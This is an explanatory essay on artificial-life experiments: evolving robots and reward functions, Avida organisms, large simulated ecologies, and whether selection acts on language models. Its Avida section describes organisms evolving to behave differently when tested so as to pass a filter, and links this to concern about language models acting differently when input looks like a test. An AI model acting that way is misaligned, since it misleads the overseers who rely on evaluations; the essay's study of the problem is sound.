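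The evolutionary explanation is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Helping spreads when

r × b − c > 0

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps and r is their relatedness. If a robot gives up 1 point so that others gain 4, the result is −1 among unrelated robots, 0 at a relatedness of 0.25 and +3 among clones.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or share it among the seven others in its group. The researchers evolved 20 populations for each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). Sharing stayed close to zero among unrelated robots. At every ratio, it became common once relatedness exceeded c/b. When the two were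 equal, sharing remained near its starting level of one half, as expected if neither choice had an advantage.

These robots helped kin only because of how the researchers had formed the groups. All the robots looked the same, started at random positions and could not remember past encounters, so they could not recognize relatives. In the 2007 experiment, even unrelated robots evolved useful signals when the program selected whole colonies, because a robot then reproduced only if its colony did well.

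### Organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University ran the other experiment in Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which researchers later evolved digital predators. Avida runs an organism's code faster if the organism performs certain calculations on numbers it receives, so it copies itself sooner. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from also becoming faster.

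Lehman and colleagues describe how his system paused after each mutation, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and let the others stay in the population. This should have kept copying rates from ever rising, but they held steady for a while and then began to climb.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers and to copy quickly the rest of the time. In a slightly different, earlier account in Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested. Either response would get a mutant past the filter.

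Such a filter favours organisms that behave differently when tested. For example, suppose an ordinary organism leaves 10 copies per round and then dies.

| Mutant | Copies under test | Copies in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster anywhere | 10 | 10 | Kept, with no advantage |
| Faster everywhere | 12 | 12 | Deleted |
| Faster only outside the test | 10 | 12 | Kept, and spreads |
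| Inactive under test, faster outside | 0 | 12 | Kept, and spreads |

The filter uses only the second column, but an organism's share of the population depends on the third. If one mutant of either of the last two kinds appears among 1,000 ordinary organisms, the ratio of its descendants to ordinary organisms grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Its descendants equal them in number after 38 rounds and outnumber them nine to one after 50. Without the filter, mutants that were faster everywhere could spread just as quickly, and they are probably more common because they don't need to recognise anything. The filter deletes them, so the only faster mutants left are those whose speed depends on where they are.

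For this to happen, the organisms must be able to detect some difference between the test and normal life, and their response to it must be heritable. The same logic applies to anything people select by testing, which is one reason researchers worry about language models that behave differently when their input looks like a test.

Ofria next gave the test environment random numbers with the same distribution as those in normal life. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the beneficial calculations only some of the time. This gave them some of the benefit without the certain deletion that always calculating would bring. In the example, an organism that calculates half the time averages 11 copies per round in the population. If it calculates during the test, it scores 12 and the system deletes it. Otherwise it scores 10 and stays. About 50 of 100 such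 mutants get through, and the system does not test their exact copies because it tests only new mutants.

These organisms no longer recognised the test. They behaved in the same random way everywhere, and some passed the test by chance. A single short test is a poor measure of behaviour that varies, even if the test looks exactly like their normal environment.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Selection could no longer favour organisms that behaved differently when tested, because he was now measuring the behaviour he wanted to limit.

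The evidence for this is anecdotal, and neither account gives the number of populations, the share of organisms that halted or how long they took to evolve. The evidence is enough to show that the behaviour can arise, but not how often a filter of this kind would fail. The improvement after Ofria randomised the numbers supports his view that the organisms had been responding to the fixed ones.

### Whether to call it deception

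Ofria's organisms clearly misled him, since his test showed slow copying in organisms that copied quickly. Selection also favoured the behaviour because it misled, as only organisms with falsely low results survived the filter. The Lausanne robots provide firmer evidence of selection, because their experiments had many repetitions and a control in which no robot could see the lights. But those experiments demonstrated only that selection favoured leaving competitors uninformed. The 2007 results can reasonably be interpreted as showing that robots also evolved to lure competitors away, but the experiment did not test this separately.

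Neither result is evidence of intent. A Lausanne robot had about 30 direct connections from its sensors to its tracks and light. Its only memory was a fading trace of having touched food or poison, and nothing in the network represented what another robot could see or would do. An Avida organism needed only an instruction that made its next step depend on the numbers it had just read. When Ofria told Discover that the organisms said "Let's play dead", he was using a figure of speech to explain the result.

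But biologists have good reasons to call signals deceptive without implying intent. Mitri describes great tits that give false alarm calls to scare others away from crowded food, and birds that fake an injury to draw predators away from their young. Biologists can test whether such signals are deceptive without knowing what a bird thinks, because if responding to a signal is harmful, receivers should evolve to respond less. The 2007 robots' attraction to blue light did weaken in the last 200 generations.

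The main argument against the word "deceive" is that it leads popular accounts to misdescribe the experiments. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) reported that related robots flashed far from the food to draw away "outsiders" introduced by the researchers. None of the four treatments in the 2007 paper introduced outsiders to a group of relatives, and the robots could not have recognised them. Abrams, in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, described cheaters that told others the poison was food, and heroes that died to save their companions. Unrelated robots did flash more at the poison than at the food, but mainly because they had stopped flashing at the food. Robots lost points at the poison but did not die. National Geographic titled its article on the 2009 paper *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, although that paper was about concealment.

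More specific words than "deception" avoid the problem. The 2009 robots concealed the food, and the 2007 robots probably gave misleading signals about it. Ofria's organisms evolved to pass a test that did not measure what he cared about, which is specification gaming. This is also deception in the biologist's sense, but that word draws attention to the organisms' supposed cunning rather than to the flaw in the test, which Ofria had to correct.

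## Predators and prey whose rewards evolve

The Lausanne robots and Ofria's organisms inherited their behaviour directly. In other simulations, evolution sets an agent's reward function, the signal that reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase. The agent must then learn during its life how to earn that reward. For example, a newborn prey may inherit a penalty for seeing predators but no skill at avoiding them.

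In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. They found that learning and evolution together were more successful at producing surviving populations than either was alone. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that learning helps an animal only if it has an innate way of judging its actions, such as feeling pain when injured, and that this "motivation system" must evolve along with the animal's behaviour.

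In many simulations of learning predators and prey, the experimenter writes the rewards instead of letting them evolve. In *Aquarium* (2024), for example, a predator earns a fixed reward for a catch, split with any other predators close by. The prey earn a reward for every step they survive and a penalty when a predator catches them. Prey that learn to flee are therefore doing what the designer's rewards encourage. If the rewards had evolved instead, we could learn something about the environment that selected them from the fact that the prey flee.

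### From birth to reproduction

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, began with a world that had no predators. Their agents are discs in a walled two-dimensional arena with simulated collisions. An agent moves by pushing on the left and right sides of its body, senses objects within 120 degrees of straight ahead, and eats food by touching it with its front. Its reward at each step is

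reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_action × force used

The two weights, w_food and w_action, are all that an agent inherits apart from energy. Its life goes as follows:

1. At birth, it receives 40% of its parent's energy, a slightly altered copy of the parent's weights, and a neural network with random connections to control its movement. Half of the mutations change a weight by less than 0.02, but about 1 in 80 changes it by more than 1.
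2. Every 1,024 steps, it updates its network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can go. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.
3. Each food item adds 1 unit of energy. One item lasts about 1,000 steps if the agent rests and about 300 if it pushes as hard as it can.
4. At each step it may die, with a probability that depends on its energy and age.
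5. At each step it may also have a child without mating. The chance rises with its energy to a maximum of 4 in 10,000. The program tries ten spots near the parent and abandons the birth if all of them are occupied, so agents in crowded places have fewer children.

The probability of death is the sum of a hunger term and an age term:

chance of death = a ÷ (1 + b × exp(c × energy)) + d × exp(f × age)

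Here a, b, c, d and f are positive constants that the researchers chose. The hunger term rises steeply when energy runs low, and the age term grows exponentially.

The reward contains nothing about staying alive or reproducing. The learning algorithm uses only the reward, while births and deaths depend on energy, age and free space. Reward weights spread if the behaviour agents learn from them happens to keep the agents' energy high.

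Kanagawa and Doya chose levels of energy use that let populations survive. None of ten test populations died out at those levels, but nine of ten did when agents used twice as much energy at rest. The researchers then ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each, with weights that started close to zero. The food weight became positive in almost every agent and usually exceeded 4.

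The weight for effort was less predictable. In three runs it became slightly negative, which discourages wasted movement, but in the other two it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have to learn something before they find any food, even though it makes adults inefficient. In a smaller arena with denser food, the rewards hardly evolved, apparently because almost any agent could feed itself.

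The strangest result was that in most runs, agents evolved a positive reward for eating poisonous food, even though it lowered their energy and they could tell it from normal food. They survived because their reward for normal food was larger. Evolution can therefore produce a positive reward for something harmful, as long as the agent does well enough overall.

### Adding predators

A follow-up study in 2025 added predators, which also learned during life and passed on their rewards. It gave both species two further weights:

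reward = w_food × food eaten + w_action × effort + w_prey × prey in view + w_predator × predators in view

This leaves out the scaling constants. For predators, "food" means prey. Prey still gained 1 unit of energy per food item. Predators used about ten times as much energy as prey, and needed about 260 units before their chance of reproducing rose much, compared with 30 for prey. All the weights started near zero, so the first predators had almost no incentive to hunt and the first prey had almost none to avoid them.

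The researchers ran the standard setting five times, with an average of 276 prey and 26 predators alive at a time. Many prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which the researchers describe as fear-like, while others evolved a positive one. The researchers traced the prey's family trees and found that lineages with a negative reward for seeing predators almost always had a positive reward for seeing other prey. Many of these lineages descended from ones in which both rewards were positive, so the positive reward for seeing other prey seems to have evolved before the negative reward for seeing predators.

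Both kinds of prey were present in every run, but in different proportions. Positive rewards for seeing predators were more common in two of the five runs and negative rewards in two others, so a single run could have suggested either result.

Predators ate only about 1% of the prey in this setting, so even perfect avoidance could raise a prey's chance of survival by only about one percentage point. In a population of under 300, luck can easily outweigh such a small advantage, which may partly explain why the runs differed. The researchers also suggest that staying near predators benefited prey, because predators chasing prey could lead other prey to food.

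### Wider mouths, clumsy hunters and pitfalls

The researchers varied the threat in several ways. A predator's "mouth" is the part of its front that can catch prey, so a wider mouth makes hunting easier.

| Threat | Average number of prey | Evolved reward for seeing the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with small mouths | 308 | Less negative than with large mouths |
| Predators with medium mouths | 276 | Positive in some lineages, negative in others |
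| Predators with large mouths | 263 | The most negative of the three mouth sizes |
| Predators whose rewards did not evolve | 319 | Negative more often than with evolving predators |
| Static pitfalls | 363 | Positive |

When predators had small mouths, prey evolved a negative reward for seeing one another. The researchers attribute this to a safer, more crowded world, where prey that kept to empty areas had more room for offspring. They also report a negative reward for food in this setting, which crowding does not obviously explain.

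The predators in the fourth row could reproduce and learn, but their children inherited the original near-zero weights unchanged, so they never learned to hunt well. They caught fewer prey and wasted more energy than evolving predators, yet prey evolved an aversion to them more readily. Prey with a positive reward for seeing these predators had fewer children the larger that reward was, and were more likely to be eaten. Neither pattern appeared with evolving predators. Aversion to the poor hunters probably evolved more readily because selection depends on how much avoidance helps as well as on how dangerous the predator is, and prey that try to avoid a poor hunter usually succeed.

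The researchers used pitfalls to test whether prey would evolve the same aversion to a danger that does not hunt. Instead, the agents evolved an attraction to pitfalls, and those with a stronger attraction had more children, even though over 80% of all deaths happened at pitfalls. Most agents crowded into the safe areas and ate the food there, so uneaten food built up around the pitfalls. An agent that went there ate well and could reproduce before it died.

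The researchers conclude that active hunting played an important part in the evolution of fear. But the pitfalls differed from predators both in not moving and in having food around them. To separate the effects of movement and food, the researchers would need pitfalls with no extra food nearby, or predators that stay in one place and leave food uneaten around them.

### Two mating strategies in one population

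Prey with opposite rewards might coexist because each kind does better when rare, or one kind might have been slowly replacing the other when the simulation ended. An earlier experiment from Okinawa, where Kanagawa and Doya also work, tested these explanations for a different pair of strategies.

In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) simulated Cyber Rodents, wheeled robots with a camera. Four robots at a time shared an arena with 4 to 16 energy sources. Two robots facing each other could mate by exchanging genomes over an infrared link. A robot with more energy was more likely to produce offspring when it mated. The program filled each new generation by drawing at random from the offspring, without an explicit fitness function.

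The set-up came from *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, by Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, which had combined learning within a lifetime with evolution of the reward functions. In the mating experiment, the researchers fixed the main rewards, for capturing energy and for mating, at 1 each. Evolution added smaller rewards that helped a robot learn these tasks faster. Faster learning led to more offspring. On average, a robot that needed one fewer step to mate, about a quarter of a second, had about one more offspring. Five other genes determined when a robot switched between feeding and mating.

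The robots differed in what they did when they saw both an energy source and the back of another robot. "Foragers" always went for the energy. "Trackers", if they had enough energy, followed the other robot's tail-lamp and waited for it to turn round. Of 70 populations that evolved for 1,000 generations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 of both. The mixed populations were the most successful at four of the seven levels of energy supply.

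Elfwing and Doya then took robots from one mixed population, combined them in fixed proportions and counted their offspring, repeating the test 100 times for each proportion. Foragers had more offspring than trackers when they made up less than about 25% of the population, and fewer when they made up more. Selection would therefore push the population back towards 25%, or one forager in each group of four. The foragers depended on trackers to follow them and wait, and a population of foragers alone averaged about 16 offspring per robot, against about 20 for trackers alone.

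This is strong evidence of a stable mixture in that population, but the result depended on the genetics. The five genes for the mating strategy were adjacent and crossover was rare, so only 0.8% of offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' strategies. Elfwing and Doya say that more frequent mixing could have prevented two distinct types from persisting. The same kind of test, with prey combined in fixed proportions, would show whether prey with opposite rewards for seeing predators also form a stable mixture.

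### Whether a negative reward is fear

A negative reward for seeing predators serves one of the functions of fear in animals. Prey cannot learn from being eaten, so they need an earlier signal of danger. If seeing a predator already gives them a negative reward, young prey can learn to keep their distance before anything has attacked them.

A negative weight alone doesn't justify calling a reward "fear". Prey in the small-mouth setting had a negative reward for seeing one another, and nobody would say they were afraid of their companions. Researchers should also be able to show that the reward evolved because of a danger and that it helps the agent avoid that danger. The stronger aversion to large-mouthed predators supports the first condition. The second has good support only where the predators hunted badly, because prey with less aversion were eaten more often there.

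A prey can also end the penalty without escaping the predator. Its sensors point forwards, so it only has to turn its back. Turning away is often the first step in fleeing, but the learning algorithm would reward it even if the prey then stood still with the predator behind it. The researchers acknowledge that fear based on vision did little to protect prey from predators approaching from behind.

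Animal fear is also much more flexible. Mice get used to a looming shadow that repeatedly does them no harm, and Li and colleagues (2026) describe how social animals adjust their fear to their companions' behaviour. In the simulation, a prey's reward weights, including the penalty for seeing a predator, stay fixed for life, although its network can learn to take more risks when energy is low. Nothing in the results suggests that the prey feel anything. "Fear-like" reasonably describes what the reward does, but "inherited aversion to the sight of predators" is more precise.

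### When reward and reproduction come apart

Singh, Lewis and colleagues distinguish an agent's reward function from the fitness function that measures its evolutionary success in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The distinction also applies to animals. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to explore. Evolution probably made exploration rewarding because it helped the rats' ancestors to find food and to escape, but a rat doesn't need to know that. Some writers apply the same distinction to AI training, though others dispute the analogy.

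*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward as aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness. A reward can lose this alignment even if the agent doesn't change, because the best reward for an agent changes when other agents learn new behaviour.

In an invented example, prey can spend their lives in an open field or in a thicket. They use 2 units of energy over a lifetime and have one child for every 3 units left over. The field provides 5 food items and has no predators. The thicket provides 8, but a prey there sees a predator for 400 steps, and predators kill three quarters of the prey before they breed. The prey have evolved this reward:

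reward = 4 × food eaten − 0.05 × steps with a predator in view

The prey get a reward of 4 × 5 = 20 in the field and 4 × 8 − 0.05 × 400 = 12 in the thicket, so they learn to stay in the field. There they have one child each, compared with an average of half a child in the thicket. Now suppose the predators become poor hunters that kill only one prey in ten, and the field later provides only 4 food items.

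| World | Reward in field | Reward in thicket | Children in field | Children in thicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predators hunt badly | 20 | 12 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Predators hunt badly and the field has less food | 16 | 12 | 0.67 | 1.8 |

In all three worlds, a prey that learns perfectly chooses the field. In the last one, the population shrinks by a third every generation, even though the prey would do much better in the thicket. More learning would not help, because the prey are already getting as much reward as they can. A mutation that lowered the penalty from 0.05 to below 0.04 per step could help, because prey would then learn to prefer the thicket and have almost three times as many children. But the mutation has to appear before the population dies out.

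Something similar may have happened to the predators in one run of the 2025 study. They had large mouths and evolved high rewards for eating and seeing prey. The number of prey then dropped suddenly, and the predators died out after about 2 million steps. The researchers conclude that being too greedy was not a stable strategy. One extinction shows only that this can happen, but it fits the rules of the simulation, in which no predator earned anything for leaving prey to breed.

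Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, deliberately created a mismatch. His simulated creatures, called Ents, received rewards for eating and having offspring, and a penalty for dying early. They also received a reward for picking up coins, which were useless. Bailey first tested Ents that had finished learning, with ten runs at each of ten coin rates. They survived when up to 30 coins fell every ten seconds, but at 50 or more, every population died out because the Ents spent too much time collecting coins.

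Bailey then let the Ents keep learning while the number of coins slowly increased. They lasted about 50% longer and collected coins at a higher peak rate, but still died out. Both the reward and the learning algorithm contributed to this. The Ents also earned rewards for offspring and lost reward by dying early, and Bailey points out that collecting fewer coins might have earned them more reward in the long run, but the algorithm did not find this strategy in time.

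The populations survived when Bailey let mothers change the rewards they passed on. A mother compares the reward she has accumulated from each source with the inherited norm for her age. If she has earned more than the norm from coins, her child gets a higher reward for coins, and if she has earned less, the child gets a lower one. This is a form of Lamarckian inheritance, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's agents passed on their own inherited weights with random changes.

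Under this rule, successful coin collectors taught their children to value coins even more, but they had fewer children than Ents that spent their time eating and mating. So the reward for coins fell from 0.3 towards zero, and the population survived even when more than 250 coins fell every ten seconds. When Bailey made the coins nourishing, the reward for them rose to its maximum and the reward for ordinary food fell.

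The main comparison used only one or two runs per condition, so it does not show how reliably the method works. In one version, the Ents' bodies could evolve as well. When the number of coins rose slowly, this version produced the largest populations in the study, made up of small, short-lived Ents that could collect nearly all the coins and still reproduce. The method failed when the number of coins rose faster, as the population died out before its rewards had adjusted. Bailey reports that this happened consistently when he repeated the run.

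## Large simulated ecologies with no goal set by the designer

In October 2025, a team led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute released a study (revised that December) of agents that have no reward, unlike the prey that evolved an aversion to predators. The agents also don't learn during their lives, so a population changes only through mutation and implicit selection. PolyWorld also relied on survival alone once its creatures could sustain themselves, but it held about 300 of them, while the largest Harvard worlds held more than 60,000 agents.

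### Water, biomass and energy

The worlds are square grids of 64 to 1,024 cells a side. Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues built the simulator and explain its rules in *DIRT*. An agent's body is made of biomass, and the agent needs energy and water to live and move. The total biomass never changes. A parent has to give each child a fixed amount, and an agent that dies leaves its biomass on the ground for others to eat. Wang and colleagues note in a shorter paper that every action uses energy and biomass. Faster movement or a stronger attack uses more energy.

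A child receives a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. Each network has about 22,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. Runs lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first, and the largest took 10 to 14 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

The team varied the agents' senses and the size of the world separately. The simplest agents sensed only the resources in their own cell. A second kind also had a compass, and a third could see the surrounding 7 by 7 block of cells as well. Each world started with one agent for every 32 cells. Most conditions had only four runs.

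### Trips between water and land

The main test took place in Beach, a world with water on one side and dry land on the other. Both sides had food, but agents that stayed on land died from lack of water.

In one 256-by-256 run without compasses, every agent that started on land died within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, couldn't find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By step 50,000 the food on land had nearly doubled and the population was shrinking. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was out of the agents' reach, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

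A population with compasses began to decline in the same way, but around step 150,000 some agents started walking inland to eat and then back to the water, a behavior the team calls mining. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population stayed largely stable for the rest of the run.

The team counted a mining event whenever the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. This measures the trips only indirectly, through their effect, but the researchers also replayed runs in a 3D viewer to check what the agents were doing.

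| Cells per side | Starting agents | Runs with mining, compass | Runs that died out, compass | Land food removed, compass | Runs with mining, no compass | Runs that died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 14% | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 20% | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 45% | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 58% | 0 of 4 | 4 |
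| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 | 82% | 0 of 4 | 4 |

For agents with a compass, larger worlds made mining dependable and extinction rare. But the first mining event removed a much smaller share of the food on land in larger worlds. This would be expected if agents walked about equally far in every world, because a trip of a given length covers less of a bigger beach. So mining did not clearly become more advanced in larger worlds.

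The compass mattered more than the size of the world. In a larger set of 192 runs at two world sizes, having a compass multiplied the rate at which populations discovered mining by about 35, while enlarging the world from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512 multiplied it by about 6. Terrain also mattered, since three of four populations without a compass mined on an island, where walking straight east or west always leads to water.

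The team reports that some behaviours appear only in large enough worlds and populations. The evidence that mining is one of them is weak. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in half of the smallest worlds. Without a compass, it appeared in one of the four largest Beach worlds, but also in one of four 256-by-256 worlds that started with 8,192 agents instead of 2,048.

### Why a larger world is safer

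A large population produces more mutants, and a locally successful mutant takes longer to replace the rest of the population, so more variety survives. In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for the institute, Walsman adds that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover.

The number of agents at the start had little effect. In 256-by-256 worlds, populations that began with 128 agents and those that began with 8,192 reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps, because the food supply limited how many could survive. When the team made food sites eight times as dense on the same map, the average peak population rose from about 1,600 to 5,400, and mining became more consistent. The number of agents a world can feed may therefore matter as much as its area, although extra food also helps clumsy agents survive.

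The team also tested whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side. It compared 4 worlds of 512 by 512, 16 of 256 by 256 and 64 of 128 by 128, with the same total area and number of starting agents in each set. Agents with a compass mined in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but the populations of many of the smallest worlds died out. The team concludes that world size changes the dynamics.

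This comparison does not quite establish that, because a large world counts as surviving if agents are alive anywhere in it. If a 512-by-512 world were 16 separate patches, each with an even chance of dying out, all 16 would die out in only about one run in 65,000.

The agents without a compass provide better evidence. In the main Beach runs, their populations lasted 55,000 to 90,000 steps in the 128-by-128 worlds and 280,000 to 1,085,000 steps in the 512-by-512 worlds. The large worlds have 16 times the area, but their populations lasted much longer than the longest-lived of 16 small worlds probably would. Geometry may be part of the reason. Doubling a world's sides quadruples the water but only doubles the shoreline where agents stray onto land, so the water should take about twice as long to lose its biomass. The large worlds' sides are four times as long, which would explain a fourfold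 difference, but the average difference was nearly thirteenfold.

### Foraging and killing by sight

In a second world, Ocean, all the agents had a compass and could attack, but only some could see. The winner of a fight could take the food on the contested cell. These are the averages for the 512-by-512 worlds:

| | With sight | Without sight |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Time spent moving | 26% | 42% |
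| Time spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Time spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per 100 attacks | 75 | 38 |

Agents that could see found food with less wandering, so the same food supply supported more of them. Sight helped more in larger worlds, increasing the average population by about 30% in the 128-by-128 worlds and nearly tripling it in the largest. Results varied less from run to run in larger worlds. A view of 3 by 3 cells was little better than blindness, and a view of 9 by 9 was no better than 7 by 7.

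The evidence on hunting is harder to interpret, because the number of kills per attack also depends on crowding. The team takes the sighted agents' rare but accurate attacks as a sign of specialised predation. These agents made between 73 and 78 kills per 100 attacks, regardless of scale. But blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where one attack could kill several of them, and in two of the four 256-by-256 runs they made more kills per attack than sighted agents did in any run.

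Agents with sight aimed better but killed less. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 11 kills per 1,000 agents per step with sight and 17 without. Because these averages cover whole populations, they can't show whether some lineages lived by hunting while others grazed.

### The designers' influence without a score

The agents change only through mutation, as Walsman claims, but the designers' choices affected which mutations spread. The designers decided that agents could attack, how much damage an attack did and what a parent had to give its child.

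The team's test of attack strength illustrates this. An agent can have up to 10 health points, and in the standard setting one attack removes all 10. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack uses 1 unit of energy and hits three times in four, and that killing a healthy agent gives the attacker food containing 4 units of energy.

| Damage per hit | Hits needed | Average energy used per kill | Gain per kill |
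|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.33 | +2.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.67 | +1.33 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 5.33 | −1.33 |

Mutations that make an agent attack more would spread in the first world and disappear from the third. Doubling the energy each attack uses would have the same effect as halving its damage. In the actual simulations, halving the damage made attacks considerably rarer and less deadly, and the agents became more numerous and spent more time moving and eating. Cutting the damage to a quarter of its original value changed little more. Newborns start with 5 health points, so a half-strength attack could still kill them in one hit.

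Designers intervene more in other platforms that don't score agents. In Ge and Cheng's arena, living costs rise once the population passes 800, which limits crowding. Isolated members of species with three or fewer members receive a subsidy, which protects newcomers that might otherwise die out. *Genesis* describes a regulator that tightens or relaxes the limits on survival to keep the population's viability between 70% and 90%, and an archive that brings back old genomes when novelty runs low. Without either one, the share of runs in which evolution stalled rose from 42% to over 90%.

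A designer can also score the world instead of its inhabitants. The agents in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life* (2026) graze and reproduce without a score, but a genetic algorithm had chosen the settings of their world to favor long lives. It scored settings by adding up the cubes of all the agents' lifetimes, so one agent that lived for 100 steps counted as much as 1,000 agents that lived for 10.

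In these studies, "no objective" therefore means only that no program ranks the agents by how well they do something. This differs from the Khepera experiments, but the result still depends on the designers, who may favour a behaviour by accident, as Yaeger did when he let agents produce offspring without losing energy.

### Artificial animals at Temple University

*Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (Hahm, 2025) used far fewer agents but gave them more complicated bodies. These "animats" had to find food and reproduce in a simulated arena 256 metres square. Some drove on wheels, some walked on four jointed legs, and some were soft, six-legged robots that moved by swelling and shrinking the cubes they were made of.

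An animat used 0.1 units of energy per step and started with 50 units, enough for 20 seconds without food. It could clone itself if it had 100 units, giving 50 to the child. It could also mate with another animat if both had enough energy and tried to mate at the same time. It lived for at most about 90 seconds.

These experiments did have a score. Like PolyWorld's start-up program, Hahm's topped up the population whenever it fell below a minimum, in this case 50. It bred most of the newcomers from tables of recent animats and of those with the highest scores for fitness or novelty. The fitness score was

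fitness = distance travelled × time spent looking at food × food eaten × (1 + number of times reproduced)

with the first two terms scaled to run from 0 to 1 and food measured in blocks of 100 units. Hahm judged each set-up by how many animats were born to other animats, as a share of the minimum population of 50.

| Body | World | Highest share born |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Flat | 48% |
| Soft cubes | Flat | 26% |
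| Jointed legs | Flat | 5% |
| Wheels | Hills, water and movable sand | 10% |

He also compared controllers on the wheeled robots. An ordinary neural network with Hebbian learning did best, peaking at 57%. More lifelike networks, whose neurons carry a voltage from one step to the next, did worse. So did a system that reasoned with logical statements such as "when food is near and I eat, my energy becomes full". Robots that acted at random failed completely. The longest family line lasted about eight generations, and no population sustained itself through births alone.

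The ordinary networks stopped improving within minutes. Hahm suspects that the animats were competing for too little food, and his settings are consistent with this. The arena had 150 food blocks that each grew by 0.02 units per step. The total of 3 units per step could keep 30 animats alive at 0.1 units each, which is 60% of the minimum population and close to the best result. This estimate is rough because animats added by the program came with their own energy. The food limit also can't explain why the robots with legs did much worse.

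The animats could fight, but in his version of the PolyWorld design Hahm removed the rule that dead animats become food, because early tests filled the world with food. Killing could still remove a competitor but could not feed the killer, so hunting had much less chance to evolve than under the rules used at Harvard. Hahm's main results concern eating and reproduction, not fighting.

### Whether scale has led to open-ended growth

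*TerraLingua* (2026) describes open-ended evolution as a process that keeps producing new and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. The Harvard populations mostly settled. In the compass run described above, the agents changed little after clearing the beach. In a 1,024-by-1,024 world, food later built up again at the ends of the beach, and some groups evolved mining again. This is closer to the Khepera robots' rediscovery of old strategies than to a new ability.

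So far, larger scale has made a limited set of foraging and fighting strategies evolve more reliably. This is still useful to a researcher studying how long-distance foraging evolves, who needs a world in which it evolves nearly every time. The choice of controller also mattered less in larger worlds. Very small networks died out in every 256-by-256 run but survived and mined consistently in the 512-by-512 runs.

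Experiments published in 2026 have not gone beyond this. In *Genesis*, evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 runs without a fitness function, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations, but the agents' complexity levelled off in all seven. A follow-up let agents change their surroundings by releasing a chemical. In ten control runs, agents used the resources needed to release the chemical but released nothing, and their behaviour was exactly as complex as in the ten runs where the chemical was released.

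One possible reason is that the worlds offer too little to do. *JaxLife* (2024) argues that this limited earlier simulations, whose agents could not discuss mathematics or build advanced machines however long they evolved. It describes a world with programmable robots for agents to use. The Harvard agents likewise had a fixed set of actions and a network that could not grow. But a richer world may not be enough. Hahm's animats could pick up sand and put it down, and often did, but they did not build or dig anything.

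Researchers may also be missing new abilities because they measure only what they expected. *TerraLingua* points out that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to decide in advance what to track, even though novelty may appear elsewhere. The Harvard team measured food, movement and attacks, and relied on its viewer for anything else. The team could test whether abilities keep growing by releasing agents from late in a run among their ancestors in the same world, much as Wagner and colleagues did with digital predators and prey.

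John says the team is now working on spreading one world across several processors. Walsman wonders what it would take to evolve something like an octopus, and whether that depends on the world's size or its design. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) presents another large simulator, in which elastic filaments swim through a viscous fluid. It too describes large-scale open-ended evolution as a long-term goal.

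## Whether natural selection acts on engineered AI systems

The agents in the Harvard simulations copied themselves once they had gathered enough resources to supply a child. Large language models do not spread in this way. A company trains a model, decides whether to release it and pays for the computers that run it. Something like natural selection could still act on these models, but only if people copy some more than others because of their traits, and later models inherit those traits.

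### A robot population and a language model

| | Evolved robots | A deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| What gets copied | The genome | The trained weights, which the company copies exactly onto many servers; its next model also reuses data, code and design |
| What varies | Genomes within each generation | Successive versions, rival companies' models, and the prompts and tools that people add |
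| Whether variation is blind | Yes, mutation is random | Mostly not, because developers make changes that they expect to help |
| Who selects, and for what | The experimenter's score, or the world through survival and reproduction | Developers, customers and users, for ability, price, safety and appeal |
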